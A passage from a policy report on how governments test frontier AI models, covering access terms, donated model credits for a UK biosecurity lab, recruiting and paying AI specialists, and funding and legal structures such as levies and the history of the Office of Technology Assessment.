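| The weights | What happens inside the model as it answers | How it behaved in the company's own use |
| Internal records | What it did before and outside the tests | Anything the company did not record or hand over |

Testers do not always need all of this. A developer also has a legitimate reason to protect the weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. Testers can work on the developer's premises, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack, or send their code for the developer to run.

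Most government access to models is voluntary. OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it worked closely with both AISI and the US centre. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI's work with developers includes recommending ways to reduce risks, according to Parallel Parliament. But a developer can refuse access, or its own government can block it, as AISI found in September 2026.

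The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office a firmer basis for access to models. The office can request access through a model's programming interface or by other technical means, including its source code. A company can still dispute what a request requires, so the office needs engineers who can specify which version they want and notice if they receive a different one.

How much testing can be done depends on how fast the runs can be completed as well as how long access lasts. If each step takes 30 seconds, one of the 200-step runs lasts 100 minutes. The full set of 1,000 runs then takes about a week with ten running at a time, but less than a day with 100. A developer that offers three weeks of access but allows only ten runs at once leaves little time to fix a faulty test, read the results and check any repairs to the safeguards. An access agreement should therefore specify the number of simultaneous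 runs and the date on which the testers will receive a version close to the final one.

Publication terms matter just as much. OpenAI could redact parts of METR's report, and the Trump administration stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments. Testers therefore need a right to publish that binds both the developer and their own government. A reasonable agreement would give the developer a fixed period to correct errors and ask for the removal of dangerous details or trade secrets, but leave the conclusions to the testers.

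### What the promised credits are worth

In October 2026 OpenAI promised £100 million in support to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab and Anthropic promised up to £100 million, according to the official description reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Together, their support could be twice the government's own £100 million.

A model credit is a prepaid right to use a company's models. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* listed the £200 million as money to be invested in the lab, but the figure is not comparable with cash because the company sets the price of each use. At the full price in the earlier example, £100 million (about $134 million) in credits would pay for about 650 runs of the longest evaluation. If the company doubled its prices, the same credits would pay for half as many.

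The credits probably cost the company less than their face value, and any that the lab never uses cost it nothing. Suppose £100 of credits uses £30 worth of chips and electricity. If the company has spare capacity, it gives up at most £30, and perhaps much less, because it has already bought the chips. If its machines are full and it has to turn away a paying customer, it gives up the whole £100.

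Anthropic can afford the gift even at its face value of £100 million, which is about 1% of the company's operating expenses last year. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that those expenses were more than $12 billion.

The companies may also gain customers. OpenAI's contribution is Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that gives vetted users access to a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* presents the programme as a way to give defenders an advantage. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, describes it alongside the company's growing government business, including a $200 million pilot with the US Defense Department and work at three national laboratories. Scientists who build their tools around GPT-Rosalind may well later recommend that their governments pay for it.

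### When the credits run out

Suppose the lab used £40 million of credits a year for five years, while the government provided its £100 million at £20 million a year. Without the credits, the lab would need twice its entire public budget to buy the same amount of AI at the companies' prices. It would have to cut its use, find a new donor or move to cheaper models.

Switching to another company's model takes time. If the lab had built an early-warning system for disease outbreaks on one model, its scientists would have to check that the new one detected the same signals without raising more false alarms. The donor could also retire its model while the lab still had plenty of credits.

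The credits could create a conflict of interest because the lab also studies biological risks that advances in AI make possible. If its scientists found that Claude or GPT-Rosalind could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, they would have to report a fault in a product they used every day, made by a company whose support they hoped to keep. They might soften their report even if the company never threatened to withdraw the credits. The credits do not fund AISI's tests, however, and a company's help with detecting diseases or developing treatments creates no obvious conflict.

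The public has a stronger claim to see the terms of a donation when the donor employs someone who recently advised the government. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, the former government AI adviser, who now leads international affairs at Anthropic. This is not evidence of improper influence.

Despite these problems, the government was probably right to accept. The lab gets models it might not be able to buy, because OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind to vetted users. It also has two main donors, so it can compare their models and would lose less if one left. Refusing would have forced the lab to spend scarce cash on model use or do less work, without making Britain any less dependent on American developers.

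The government could reduce the risks by writing a few conditions into the agreements:

- The credits last for a fixed period, and a donor must give a year's notice before ending them.
- The agreement sets the price at which the lab uses them, including for newer models.
- The lab may publish unfavourable findings about a donor's model without the donor's approval, leaving out only dangerous details and trade secrets.
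- The donor may not train its models on the lab's work or let its sales staff see it.
- The lab reports each year how many credits it used and for what.
- AISI negotiates its own access separately, so that a dispute over a test cannot affect the lab's credits.

The lab should also keep its most important tools compatible with a second model, ideally an openly released one that runs on Isambard-AI or Zenith. It could not afford to replace all its credits with cash, but it would not have to. If the early-warning system used a tenth of the £40 million a year in credits, £4 million in cash would run it for another year while the lab moved it to a different supplier.

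## How can governments recruit and keep AI specialists?

A specialist who joins a government testing body probably earns less than half of what an AI developer would pay. Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that testing experts were even harder to recruit than other staff because they could easily earn more in industry, FedScoop reported. Governments also hire slowly, exclude many foreigners and sometimes dismiss people they have just recruited.

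### The pay gap

The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Misuse Red Team* listed pay of £65,000 to £145,000 in September 2026. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) listed $121,785 to $197,200 at the US centre in February.

The EU AI Office hires its technology specialists as contract staff, who are paid on a common EU scale. The lowest grade for such specialists has a basic salary of €4,449 a month, according to *Remuneration* (2025) by Fusion for Energy, another EU body. Under the grading in the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025), a recruit with at least 17 years of experience starts three grades higher, at €6,445 a month.

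Pay figures for developers are less reliable. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* cites median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. The institute is a think tank that wants higher pay for federal AI staff. It took the figure from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay, usually including shares. The figure doesn't separate salary from shares, so the table assumes $300,000 in cash and $200,000 in shares. The table also assumes exchange rates of $1.34 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro.

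| Public employer | Pay per year | Top of the range in dollars | Gap without company shares | Gap with company shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £65,000 to £145,000 | $194,000 | $106,000 | $306,000 |
| US centre | $121,785 to $197,200 | $197,000 | $103,000 | $303,000 |
| EU AI Office | €53,400 to €77,300, before allowances | $89,000 | $211,000 | $411,000 |

The table compares the best-paid public posts with an ordinary company post, so the pay gap between two equally senior people is probably wider. On the other hand, AISI pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, worth about £21,600 a year at the top level. EU staff receive family allowances. In a 2024 example from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, a specialist with more than five years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner would take home about €4,670 a month, or €6,170 with two small children.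 Company shares may also be hard to sell or lose their value.

Public pay is not catching up. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, an AISI advertisement from 2025, lists the same total pay for the two most senior levels as the 2026 advertisement. AISI has since raised the base salary at those levels by £5,835 and cut the allowance on top of it by the same amount, which improves the pension but not the monthly pay.

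### What it would cost to match developers

AISI would need about £13 million a year to match developers' pay for 50 researchers. The estimate assumes that:

- each researcher now earns £110,000, the midpoint of AISI's middle pay level;
- a developer would pay $500,000, or about £373,000;
- AISI would replace the value of the shares with cash;
- payroll taxes, pensions and everyone else's pay would stay the same.

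The difference is about £263,000 a person, or £13.2 million for all 50. That is 22% of AISI's £60 million annual budget. Matching only the assumed $300,000 in cash would cost £5.7 million, a little under 10% of the budget.

The US centre could not afford full matching or matching the cash alone. If its 50 researchers each earned $160,000, around the middle of its pay range, full matching would cost $17 million a year, 1.7 times its regular budget, and matching the cash alone would cost $7 million.

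These sums are probably too low. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and those outside the 50 would expect a rise too. A developer that wanted a particular researcher could also raise its offer. A smaller increase is easier to defend. Paying 50 people £30,000 more each would cost £1.5 million, and might be enough for someone who already wants the job but has a family to support in London.

### Special pay scales

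AISI adds a technical allowance to an ordinary base salary, which already takes its pay above the civil service's standard scale for digital staff. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, so almost half of the pay comes from the allowance.

This lets AISI compete without raising pay across the civil service, but it can also draw specialists away from other departments. The UK government's *A review of Government Science Capability* (2024) found that departments set their own pay and that pay levels differed as a result. If a security researcher leaves the health ministry for AISI, AISI gains a tester but the government has no more specialists than before.

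American agencies are more limited in what they can pay. The America First Policy Institute puts the 2025 cap on most federal salaries at $195,200, and the cap on total pay, including bonuses, at $250,600. An agency could add at most $55,400 to the pay of a researcher already earning the maximum salary. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, can approve higher "critical position pay" for individual posts.

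### Faster hiring, and who may apply

Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Direct-hire authority shortens this by letting an agency with a severe shortage of candidates choose any qualified applicant without scoring and ranking them all. NIST used this authority for a research post at the US centre in 2026, and OPM has approved it for technical AI jobs across government until 2028.

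Direct hiring removes some protection against favouritism, because managers no longer have to justify a ranking. It also does not shorten security clearance, which usually takes two to six months and sometimes longer. The Institute for Law & AI recommends interim clearances, which let a recruit start work while the full check continues. Agencies use them unevenly, perhaps because officials fear being blamed if a recruit later fails the check.

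Nationality rules further limit whom governments can hire. The US centre employs only American citizens and the AI Office only citizens of EU countries, so neither could hire an Indian researcher with ten years' experience at a developer in San Francisco. AISI encourages applicants of any nationality, though some of its posts need security clearance that requires at least two years' residence in the UK.

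The AI Office's hiring process adds more hurdles. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) requires a second EU language and a pass in a standard multiple-choice test. The Commission invited applications by 8 September 2026 for about 40 posts during 2027, including lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and reserved the right to cancel them if the budget fell short. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended up to six. A strong machine-learning engineer could easily accept another offer while waiting.

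These powers don't help a body that has no vacancies. By 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page listed all six teams as "not hiring at this time". The page gives no reason, though Congress had not yet approved the larger budget the administration had requested.

### Temporary staff

Governments can also borrow people who would never take a permanent public job.

| Arrangement | What it solves | What it costs |
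|---|---|---|
| Tour of duty, often two years | Engineers can serve without giving up a career in industry | High turnover, and clearance may use up months of a short term |
| Secondment from a company | The government gets recent knowledge of how developers work | The person expects to return to a company the government may have to test |
| Secondment from a university or non-profit | The two employers can share the salary | The home institution may want the person back in the middle of a project |
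| Research fellowship | Young scientists can try government work | The research may stop when the fellowship ends |
| Part-time expert post | Professors and engineers can keep their main jobs | The expert may be unavailable in an emergency and has two employers' interests to consider |

The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. The Pentagon has a separate staff exchange with companies. The US centre takes fellows through the National Academies, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also offered guest researcher arrangements. Part-time experts in the federal government may work up to 130 days a year.

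Turnover is the biggest drawback of relying on short terms. A team of 50 people on two-year terms must replace 25 of them a year. If each new arrival needs three months to learn the testing software and the team's earlier results, the team loses more than six person-years annually. A recruit who waits six months for clearance after starting cannot see secret material for a quarter of the term.

A permanent core of staff can limit the damage by keeping the test records and training newcomers. The government can also make it easier for specialists to stay or come back. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that, for up to three years after completing a tour, people be allowed to apply for ordinary federal jobs without competing against the public. An engineer could then spend a year at a developer and return with newer skills. Former Peace Corps volunteers already have a similar right.

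### Two American hiring drives

The Biden administration hired about 250 people through its AI talent surge between October 2023 and October 2024. It is unclear how many remain. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed probationary employees, among other cuts, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). Recent recruits were the most at risk of dismissal. The administration also closed 18F, a technology team that served other agencies.

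By June 2026 nearly 20,000 IT workers had left the federal government under Trump, a net loss of about 16,700 after new hires. Many of them maintained payroll systems or websites and would not have been AI specialists. But a government that starts its cuts with people on probation will lose its newest skills first. The same risk remains at the US centre, where a recruit may have to serve a one-year trial and then leave unless officials certify in writing that keeping them serves the public interest.

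The US Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force in December 2025. The programme aimed to hire 1,000 people a year, mostly early in their careers, for terms of one to two years. Fortune (2025) put their pay at $150,000 to $200,000, so they could earn more than junior researchers at the US centre.

More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, but getting recruits into their jobs took longer. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reported that by May 2026 the programme had hired about 200 people, but only about ten had started. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reported that about 500 were at work by mid-November. That is around 80 new starters a month since May, a respectable pace for the federal government, but OPM had planned to have the first 1,000 in place by September. The OPM director nonetheless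 said the programme was going really well, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

Part of the delay may arise because OPM finds and assesses candidates, but each agency must hire them and pay their salaries from its own budget. An older graduate scheme, the Presidential Management Fellows programme, worked similarly and charged agencies $8,000 for each person they hired. Over its last ten years, about half of the finalists never got a federal job. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to give OPM $50 million to pay a third of each Tech Force salary, which would give agencies less reason to hesitate to hire.

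The Tech Force has also done little for AI safety so far. It concentrates on introducing AI and replacing old computer systems, and its listed projects do not include testing frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI argues that such testing would fit the programme and attract better applicants, because engineers can rarely do comparable national security work elsewhere. OPM's director has since suggested separate tracks for individual departments. A track for the US centre would let it recruit cheaply through an existing system, provided it could pay the salaries.

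It is too early to know how many will stay. In an interview that OPM published, Kupor said he expected many members to move to the private sector after two years, but also wanted the talent to remain in government for the long term. To achieve both, the programme will need to offer some members permanent jobs.

### CISA's losses

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect American government networks and essential services such as electricity. It needs some of the same people as AI testing bodies, especially those who can find flaws in software.

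About 1,000 people, nearly a third of the workforce, left CISA in the first months of Trump's second term, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Around 600 of them accepted a buyout, and almost all senior officials left. The administration had wanted a smaller agency, and its 2026 budget proposed cutting CISA from 3,732 posts to 2,649.

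It then changed course. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary said CISA probably needed about 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year. In September about 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for clearance. On 25 November, according to MeriTalk, the White House said the agency had added more than 200 people in essential roles, expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months and had waived its hiring limits.

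CISA lost roughly 200 people a month in the first half of 2025. Hiring 600 in a year means adding 50 a month, a quarter of that rate. According to a congressional hearing six days before the White House announcement, CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. If that figure already included the 200 recruits, hiring the next 400 would leave CISA almost 600 short of its January 2025 level, even if nobody else resigned.

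Losing staff also does more damage than the headcount shows. A departing manager may have known which engineer to phone at a power company during an attack, and a new recruit has to rebuild that relationship. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, warned that it would be hard to win people back after officials had publicly criticised the agency and pushed staff out.

An AI testing body whose only problem is low pay would probably lose people more slowly than CISA, which the administration chose to shrink quickly. But such bodies are far smaller than CISA. The US centre has a few dozen employees in six teams, and two or three resignations could leave it without anyone who understands biological tests. Governments that expect to need a team again in a year should think carefully before closing it to save one year's salaries.

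### What attracts people besides money

AISI has recruited former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind even though developers pay more, so pay is not the only factor. It advertises access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom from product deadlines, opportunities to publish and direct influence on policy. The advertisement doesn't prove that these benefits attract recruits, but they are sensible ones to offer, because universities can rarely provide the first two and developers may restrict the others.

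Several of these attractions depend on decisions outside AISI's control. In September 2026 it promised applicants access to models before release, but that same month it could not test some of the newest ones. The US centre has a similar problem, because scientists who want to build a reputation by publishing may avoid a body that keeps its assessments secret. Two changes of director within a few months, one of them a dismissal, will not have reassured applicants either.

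Accounts from CISA suggest that people may stay for the work itself. One former senior official told Axios, "I don't know anyone who wanted to leave." This is one person's impression, and those who stayed silent may have felt differently. But it fits the departures, which followed buyouts, layoffs and early retirement offers.

Survey evidence is more limited and covers the federal workforce as a whole. In one survey that the America First Policy Institute cites, only 47% of workers believed their workplace meaningfully recognised differences in performance. Only 7% of federal employees are under 30, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Young researchers may reasonably worry about having few colleagues their age and little reward for unusually good work.

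In the UK government review, all departments reported similar difficulty attracting and keeping people with important science and engineering skills, and slow recruitment was a significant problem. Employers can fix slow recruitment without raising salaries. AISI's own process may still be slow, since applicants can face an initial assessment and up to five interviews or tests.

### Company shares and the next job

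People who move between governments and AI developers bring useful knowledge with them. For example, a former OpenAI engineer can tell a government team which internal records to ask for, and a former government tester can teach a developer how to prepare a model for a serious safety test. AISI's red team also works with researchers still employed at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Tech Force is designed to let people move between government and industry. Its partners include OpenAI, Google and xAI, which may nominate employees for temporary service and have agreed to consider its members for jobs afterwards. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that critics were concerned that people would return to their companies after working on government systems and seeing sensitive data. The prospect of a job at an AI company also adds to the risk that the industry will capture a government body that tests its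 models.

Shares in AI developers create a more immediate conflict of interest. A tester who still holds $400,000 of shares in a developer could lose money by writing a damaging report on its model, or make money by writing one on a rival's. US conflict-of-interest rules forbid federal employees from taking official action that could unduly benefit them financially. Staff at the US centre must also file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after.

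To avoid conflicts of interest, governments can make testers sell their shares or keep them off work involving the companies whose shares they own. The America First Policy Institute says that having to sell most of their shares deters experts from joining. According to Fortune, Tech Force members do not have to sell, and those on leave from a company must take unpaid leave. They can expect to keep shares they have not yet fully earned, but the companies and government ethics offices may have to review each case.

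Barring testers from work on companies whose shares they hold works less well in a small team. If three of eight members hold OpenAI shares, only five can test an OpenAI model, and the other three should arguably not test models from its closest competitors either. A testing body would do better to require staff to sell their shares if they can. Staff who cannot sell could work on general methods, or on openly released models from companies with no direct stake in the result.

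AISI's advertisement does not mention shares in AI developers. The AI Office's call says only that rules on conflicts of interest apply. Both organisations could reduce applicants' uncertainty by stating in their advertisements which shares recruits would have to sell and when.

Cooling-off rules restrict what people do after they leave government. US law permanently bars former officials from lobbying the government about a specific contract or similar matter that they handled. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency on any matter for a year. The US rules generally don't stop a tester from taking a job at the company whose model they have just examined. EU staff must report any new job they take within two years of leaving, and their institution can forbid it or impose conditions if it conflicts with their earlier work. Britain's business appointment rules let the government delay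 some moves or attach conditions.

A testing body could add a narrower rule that nobody may join a developer within six months of testing its models. It would be fair to pay people while they wait. If ten AISI researchers earning £110,000 left for such jobs each year, paying them for six months would cost £550,000, less than 1% of the institute's budget. A two-year ban would cost four times as much. It would also put off far more applicants, because after two years away from frontier models a researcher would have lost much of the knowledge that both employers wanted.

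## What legal and budget arrangements help such bodies last?

A public testing body with good staff and enough computing power can still fail if its funding stops, a minister changes its mandate, the government suppresses its findings, or the people it warns about a serious danger have no duty to listen. Protecting it against one of these threats often does nothing about the others.

| Threat | What helps | What does little |
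|---|---|---|
| The money stops | A budget set for several years, or a levy that the body may keep and spend | A founding law with no money attached |
| The mandate changes | Duties written into law | A larger budget |
| The government suppresses the findings | A legal duty to publish, and a head whom ministers cannot easily dismiss | A levy on industry |
| Nobody has to listen | A duty on developers or ministers to respond, or a power to restrict a model | Independence from ministers |

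Since 2025 the administration has changed the US centre's mandate, removed a director and stopped the centre from publishing, and nobody has had to act on its test results. The centre still received its regular $10 million throughout.

AISI has been luckier with publication, but its staff would have few options if ministers imposed a similar halt. They are under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to *AI oversight*, a column in Mint. A duty to publish would therefore work better with an exception to those agreements that lets staff report a suppressed finding to a parliamentary committee.

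A second public body can also limit the damage if one body's work is halted. Rost, who compared six ways of governing AI, counts redundancy and having no single point of failure as parts of institutional resilience. New York State will soon provide some redundancy in the United States. Under amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, its Department of Financial Services will make and enforce rules for frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The White House cannot dismiss that department's staff or stop its reports, although Congress could override the state law.

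The duty to listen can be weak or strong. A weak version might require a developer to explain in writing, within two weeks, why it had rejected a tester's advice. Anthropic has proposed a stronger version in a draft federal bill, which Politico reported and Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* summarises. Evaluators under the Commerce Department would judge whether a model posed an imminent risk, and the department could then ask a federal court to halt it. The risk would have to involve $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to at least 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Nobody would be required to act on a finding of lesser harm.

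### Annual budgets, longer settlements and gifts

Congress approves the US centre's funding every year. This gives elected members a regular chance to ask what the public gets for the money, but it also means the centre cannot safely promise researchers a salary beyond the next budget.

The British government set AISI's £240 million budget for four years at once. This lets managers plan a long study and hire the people to finish it. It does not guarantee the money, because ministers can move it to something else and a new government can reopen the whole settlement.

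Charities and companies can approve funding faster than a legislature, but they can also withdraw it at any time. A company may also be funding the people who judge its products, a problem that model credits already raise for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. Truthout notes that under Anthropic's draft bill, AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries. Evaluators would then have the same reason to be lenient as auditors whom developers hire directly, unless every company had to pay a set amount into a common fund.

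### A levy that raises $100 million

A compulsory charge on developers would create such a fund. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a tax on AI revenue and a tax on tokens among the options for American lawmakers. The paper is mainly about public revenue and corporate behaviour, but a legislature could reserve the revenue from a small tax of either kind for testing.

The necessary rate is low. Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* puts Anthropic's revenue at $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including about $17 billion in the third quarter. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* traces the figures to an amended filing with the US financial regulator. OpenAI has published no equivalent accounts, but Reuters reported in October, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the company was presenting investors with annualised revenue of $50 billion.

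| Revenue on which developers pay | Amount | Rate that raises $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the 12 months to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | 0.28% |
| Anthropic, third quarter multiplied by four | $68 billion | 0.15% |
| Anthropic's $68 billion plus OpenAI's $50 billion | $118 billion | 0.085% |

At the lowest of these rates, a developer would pay 85 cents on every $1,000 of sales. The total would match the $100 million a year that Representative Obernolte thought the US centre would need.

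Revenue is a better base for a levy than profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), so a levy on operating profit would have raised nothing from the company.

But charging a fixed percentage of revenue would give a small team an unstable budget. At 0.15%, Anthropic would have paid about $7 million on its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, and would owe about $102 million on revenue of $68 billion. If the market fell as fast as it rose, the team would have to dismiss most of its staff.

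The legislature can avoid this by setting the total first and then dividing it among the developers. New York has chosen this method. Large frontier developers will pay proportional shares of the cost of a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The office must publish annual reports on AI safety starting in 2028. Based on the figures in the table, Anthropic would pay about $58 million of a $100 million budget and OpenAI about $42 million.

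The companies would argue over those shares. According to Financial Express, Anthropic counts the full value of certain sales made through cloud marketplaces as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Two developers with identical customers could therefore receive different bills. Google is a harder case because it puts its models into products such as search, and somebody has to decide how much of the income comes from AI. A levy law would need its own definition of revenue and an auditor to apply it.

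### What drug and nuclear fees have done

Two American regulators already get most of their money from fees paid by the industries they oversee. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a 2026 budget of $7,069 million, of which $3,641 million (52%) comes from fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) plans to recover $818.8 million (84%) of its $971.5 million budget through fees, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

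Fees reduce what taxpayers pay for the FDA and the NRC, but Congress still controls how much each agency can spend. Every year it decides how much the FDA may collect in fees and use. It also has to renew most fees on medical products every five years, and the current programmes for prescription drugs, generic drugs and medical devices end in September 2027. Congress sets the NRC's budget too, and the NRC then bills the industry for most of it.

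They did not protect the NRC's staff either. The agency expected to have about 121 fewer people doing its core work in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because of the government's deferred resignation scheme and other voluntary departures. Its standard hourly charge rose from $318 to $337, partly because fewer people share the overheads. President Trump also ordered the agency to cap fees for particular services, so that companies could predict their costs and the agency would have a reason to work faster. A president who wanted quicker approvals of AI models could do the same to a testing body.

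The NRC expects to collect $188.2 million from charges for specific work, such as reviewing a licence application, and $630.6 million from annual fees. An American testing body would need mostly annual fees, because developers don't have to apply to it for permission to release a model. Public money covers $13.7 million in NRC fees that non-profit educational institutions would otherwise owe and $10.4 million in costs not recovered from small entities. Similar exemptions for universities and start-ups would be worth including in an AI levy.

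The FDA's funding has grown faster in programmes where companies pay fees. Between 2021 and 2026, its fee income rose by 32% and its public funding by 4%. Fees now cover 73% of the human drugs programme but only about 1% of the food programme. If AI developers paid for tests of new models, funding for those tests might also grow, while slower research, such as studying how test scores relate to real attacks, stayed on a flat public budget.

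Congress tried to stop fees from replacing public money. An FDA report on its drug fees lists three legal conditions for collecting and spending them, one of which sets a minimum for the agency's ordinary funding, based on its 1997 level. An AI levy should have a similar safeguard, although it can cause trouble when budgets are tight. Citeline's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reports that FDA employees feared the agency could meet some of the spending conditions only by cutting work other than product reviews.

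Fees give industry a place in negotiations. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that FDA officials and industry representatives met to settle the terms of the next drug-fee programme and agreed on changes to a pilot scheme. Companies also ask about the agency's spending, since higher spending generally means higher fees. Citeline reports continuing concern that the fees have too much influence, and expected that concern to affect the talks.

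This is good evidence of influence over how the agency works, but it does not show that a company's fee has ever changed the decision on its drug. A legislature that wanted the money without the negotiations could set an AI levy itself, publish the formula, and let developers comment on the same terms as the public.

### Three legal forms

AISI and the US centre are units inside ministries. Ministers can create such units quickly and can change or close them just as easily. A multi-year budget protects a unit only while ministers want it to exist.

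A legislature sets a statutory agency's duties and powers in law. Ministers cannot abolish the agency or give it new legal duties on their own, so its mandate is much more secure. This form also suits a body that needs to demand records or restrict a model. However, the law takes time to pass and to correct later.

An independent institute might be a charity, a university centre or a non-profit company that receives public money. Its managers can publish without a minister's approval if the funding agreement says so, and they can offer salaries above government pay scales. But the institute has no power over developers unless a law gives it some, and the government can let the agreement expire. This form is better suited to research than to inspections. A ministry unit could also protect some research from political pressure by paying an independent institute to do it, though the unit's own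 tests would still be exposed to that pressure.

### What a founding law can fix

A founding law can list a body's duties, require it to publish within a set time, give it a right to information and specify who appoints its head. Each provision guards against a particular threat. If the law only listed duties, for example, ministers could leave every report unpublished.

Protecting the head of such a body from dismissal has become harder in the United States. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president had lawfully fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although Congress had allowed their removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the Court left open the possibility of such limits only at an agency that "exercises no part of the executive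 power".

American lawmakers may therefore have to choose between giving such a body powers and protecting its head from dismissal. If the US centre could order a developer to withdraw a model, the president could almost certainly dismiss its director at will. A purely advisory body might escape the ruling if Congress placed it outside the executive branch, but nobody would have to follow its advice. Other countries do not face this constraint. The UK Parliament, for example, could give AISI's head a fixed term and require a committee to approve any dismissal.

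Writing a body into law can also narrow its work. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports a law for the US centre, but MeriTalk reports that he wants it to focus on standards, which he sees as NIST's strength. At the same hearing, Obernolte called the centre's model evaluations essential for other regulators. A law that followed Kratsios's preference could secure the centre's future but severely limit the evaluations that make it useful.

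A later legislature can rewrite any of these provisions, repeal the whole law, or leave the law in place but not fund it.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute in 1972 because members were tired of depending on experts from the executive branch. Agencies would propose a weapon or an energy programme and then supply the scientists who testified for it. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

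The law gave OTA many of the protections that people now propose for AI testing bodies. Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* sets them out:

- A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set its policy and appointed its director for up to six years.
- Executive agencies had to give it information when it asked.
- The committee that requested a study had to receive the results, and OTA could also release them to the public, with exceptions for matters such as national security.
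- Congressional committee chairs, the board or the director in consultation with the board could start a study, so the White House had no say.

OTA produced about 750 assessments, papers and other documents over more than two decades, on subjects from defence to health care. It analysed the likely effects of a technology and set out choices without recommending one. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and for much of that time it employed up to 143 people, along with many contractors.

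OTA's critics had three main complaints. Reports could take 18 months or more, and Congress had sometimes already voted by then. Other bodies, including the Congressional Research Service, seemed to do similar work. And some Republicans thought OTA was biased, especially after it questioned President Reagan's plan for a ballistic missile shield. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls in 1984 but accused at least one OTA division of trying to discredit the plan. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman and physicist, later replied that OTA had seen that the technology would not work as claimed and had said so.

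*Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an account from the period, found these complaints strikingly similar to concerns that members had raised before OTA existed. But the balance of power in Congress changed in 1995, when Republicans took control with a programme called the Contract With America and a promise to shrink the government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, conceded that OTA had "good, solid professionals" but argued that other agencies could do the work.

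Some members of Congress tried to save part of OTA. One plan would have cut 50 of about 190 jobs and moved the rest to the Congressional Research Service, at a cost of $15 million instead of $22 million. Senate appropriators objected that the merger would harm that service, and the plan failed. Congress voted $3.6 million for an orderly closure, and OTA had no funding after February 1996.

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so the office still has a legal structure, duties and powers, but no staff or money. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to revive it, but the final budget didn't include the money.

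OTA's closure is strong evidence that a statute cannot keep a body open by itself, but weaker evidence about which extra protection would have worked. A levy might have helped, but Congress could have ended that too. OTA's main weakness may have been that only Congress used its work officially, and nobody else needed an OTA report before acting. By contrast, drug companies cannot sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so they would resist the FDA's closure. An AI testing body would be harder to close if others relied on it for work such as licensing auditors or checking models before government departments bought them.

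Congress eventually rebuilt some of the capacity it gave up when the Office of Technology Assessment closed, but it did so slowly. It asked its audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office, to try a technology assessment, and the first one came out in November 2002, about seven years after the closure. By 2019 the audit office had completed 16 assessments and planned to expand its science and technology team from 49 analysts to 140.

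### The case for staying informal

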